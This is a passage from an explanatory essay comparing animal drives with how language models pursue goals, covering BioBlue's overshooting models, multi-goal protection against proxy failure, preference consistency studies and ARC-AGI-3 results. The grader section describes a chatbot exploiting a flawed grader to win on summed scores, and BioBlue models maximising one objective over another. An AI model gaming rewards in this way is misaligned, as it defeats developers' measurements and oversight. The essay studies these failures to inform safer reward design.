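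The fourth is that long, repetitive tasks gradually push a model's internal activity into an unusual state. Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this to human boredom or fatigue, but warn against taking the comparison too literally.

The task also made some mistakes look like maximisation. The models could add to a variable but not subtract from it. After eating 30 units too many, a model had to wait about thirty steps for the variable to drift back down, so overshoots accumulated. This could explain a moderate overshoot, but hardly a model eating 325 units at once.

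Weak ability is another plausible cause. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a simulation in which copies of a model share a fishery. GPT-4o mini took too many fish at the start and the stock soon collapsed, while the larger GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 took less than half and were still fishing after twelve months. The models in *BioBlue* also had no room to reason in writing before they replied, which current models usually do.

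*EcoGym* (2026) gave newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, long tasks in simulated economies. In one, an agent working as a freelancer settled into a routine of looking at jobs, submitting solutions and restoring its energy, which the task required. This suggests that newer models can meet a bodily need while earning money, but the task was too different from *BioBlue*'s to show that they would avoid the failures found there. Running *BioBlue*'s four tasks on the best current models, with and without written reasoning, would be a better test.

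### Whether more goals protect against chasing one

Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, argue that having many goals protects an agent from pursuing any one of them too far. Hunger, thirst and lust are each proxies, or stand-ins, for evolutionary fitness, and following any one of them without limit would harm an animal. In their account, separate circuits in the hypothalamus pursue different basic goals, and the striatum acts as a "parliament" that settles which goal controls behaviour. They describe addiction and rumination as states in which a person gets stuck on one goal.

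This account is plausible for animals, but the *BioBlue* models had two explicit objectives and still pursued one at the expense of the other. An agent's behavior therefore depends on how it combines its goals as well as on how many it has.

Suppose three graders score a chatbot's answers, and a good answer gets 4 points from each. Another answer exploits a flaw in the first grader and gets 14 points from it but none from the others. If the scores are simply added, the flawed answer wins by 14 to 12. If each grader's score is capped at 5, the good answer wins by 12 to 5, because the cap stops a huge success on one measure from making up for failure on the rest. Food similarly loses value as hunger is satisfied. In a related proposal, Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that developers train models on rewards that level off or fall when there is too much of something.

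The graders also need to make different mistakes. If all three give high marks to long answers regardless of content, a chatbot can exploit them all at once. Similarly, raters who are impressed by confident writing could score it too highly on helpfulness, accuracy and politeness. An animal's drives are safer in this respect, because a sweetener that satisfies hunger without providing calories doesn't also satisfy thirst.

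Kurth-Nelson and colleagues extend their argument to groups. In a population of agents that all play rock, a newcomer that plays paper will take over, and then scissors will beat paper, without any agent getting better at the game. A mixed population has to find new strategies. They therefore want AI systems to have different objectives, which would be a safeguard even if each system pursued only one.

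### What models say they prefer

Reward mixtures show what developers encouraged, but a finished model may have different goals. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, looks for a model's goals in its choices between outcomes. If the model prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. If its preferences are all consistent in this way, researchers can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the model always prefers the outcome with the higher number. If the model instead prefers C to A, no such numbers exist. A model that chose at random would contradict itself in this way on a quarter of all sets of three outcomes.

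Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more consistent preferences. They conclude that capable models have values of their own, and that controlling outward behaviour may not be enough to steer them.

A model with consistent preferences may still have several goals, since scalarisation (combining many wants into one score) can produce a consistent ranking. Consistent preferences also don't imply that the model has drives, because a ranking of outcomes doesn't show whether any want rises and falls with need. A model might also give consistent answers because it has learned from text what people usually prefer.

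A stated preference should also stay the same under changes that don't affect the outcomes, such as listing them in the opposite order, describing them in other words or allowing the model to say that it has no preference. If the ranking changed, the utilities would partly reflect how the question was asked.

Some evidence suggests that models' stated leanings are easy to change. *Bioalignment* (2026) measured how much models favour biological solutions to engineering problems over artificial ones. A few million tokens of further training, a tiny amount for a language model, shifted this leaning in small models. The paper also warns that nobody knows how a model's stated probabilities relate to the decisions it would make. A better test of a preference would be whether the model gives something up for it in a long task, as the rats gave up brain stimulation for sugar.

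### Games that do not state their goal

Whatever today's models want, they can take up a very wide range of goals they have never had before. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games, tests an especially difficult version of this ability. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of legal actions, but gets no rules, description of the objects or stated goal. It has to experiment, work out what its actions do, decide what would count as winning, and then plan how to win.

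The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people playing for the first time. A model gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this baseline comes from tests on about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill.

In March 2026 the best models scored about half a percent. By the end of the year, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the standard set-up, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. In this set-up a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *Results* lists six models from three companies above 95%, apparently with similar adapters.

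The ARC-AGI-3 models do much more than the Sokoban network, which could plan for new target squares but only to put boxes on them. These models worked out what each game required and planned for it, using the same weights for every game. This is still a limited test, and easier than dealing with Benito's neighbours, because the games' rules never involve chance and each game has a definite end.

A model could earn these scores without containing a single planner that it uses for every goal. Some of the planning takes place in what the model writes. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, invented a compact notation to record objects, rules and the next steps of its plan. When ARC Prize let it write and run code in a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where patrols would go. Its general ability may therefore have been to build a suitable planner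 for each game.

Software around a model can also improve its performance. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and use it to plan. This raised scores on the public games to about 99% without changing the weights. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6's score by changing two settings, one of which kept the model's reasoning between moves. A score therefore measures the network together with its memory and tools.

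Long hidden reasoning may matter less than these results suggest, since GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none". But it could build on its earlier output, so this score does not prove that it planned entirely within the network. As with rhymes and code, researchers would have to disable the mechanism behind one kind of planning to see whether other kinds depend on it.

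### Signals that persist, fade and compete

Reward training gives a language model tendencies that compete with each other, as an animal's drives do. But it gives the model almost no signals that persist after training or that fade once the model has met a need.

Post-training leaves lasting tendencies, such as refusing to explain how to make toxic gas, but the rewards normally stop when training does. No grader scores the chatbot as it talks to a customer, and nothing like hunger builds up inside it if it has not helped anyone for an hour. The next conversation starts with the same weights. The tendencies may not be very durable, whereas a rat still gets hungry even after training changes what it does when hungry. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) cites earlier findings that further training on something else can remove a model's safety behaviour almost by accident.

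Some rewards fade during training. GRPO reinforces only answers that beat the group's average, so once every answer passes a test, that test has no further effect. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) builds on this idea by adjusting each reward's weight according to how far the model has already mastered it. But this fading reflects learning rather than a temporarily satisfied need. A mouse that has drunk its fill will be thirsty again tomorrow without having forgotten how to drink, whereas a mastered test has an effect again only if the model starts to fail it.

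Language models most closely resemble animals with many evolved drives in that their tendencies compete. A request for a dangerous shortcut activates a chatbot's tendencies to help and to refuse, much as shard theory would predict. Because the chatbot produces one answer at a time, something in the network has to settle which tendency prevails. This would be true even if the graders had given each answer only one overall score.

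A developer could supply the missing properties by giving a model a variable that changes as it works, such as a limited energy budget, and rewarding it during training for keeping that variable within range. The variable would persist after training, and the model's reason to restore it would fade once it was back in range. Researchers could then add a second variable that the model had never seen. If the model kept both in range without further training, it would have learned something general about managing needs. If it let one go far out of range, as GPT-4o mini did, it would probably have learned only how to manage the first.
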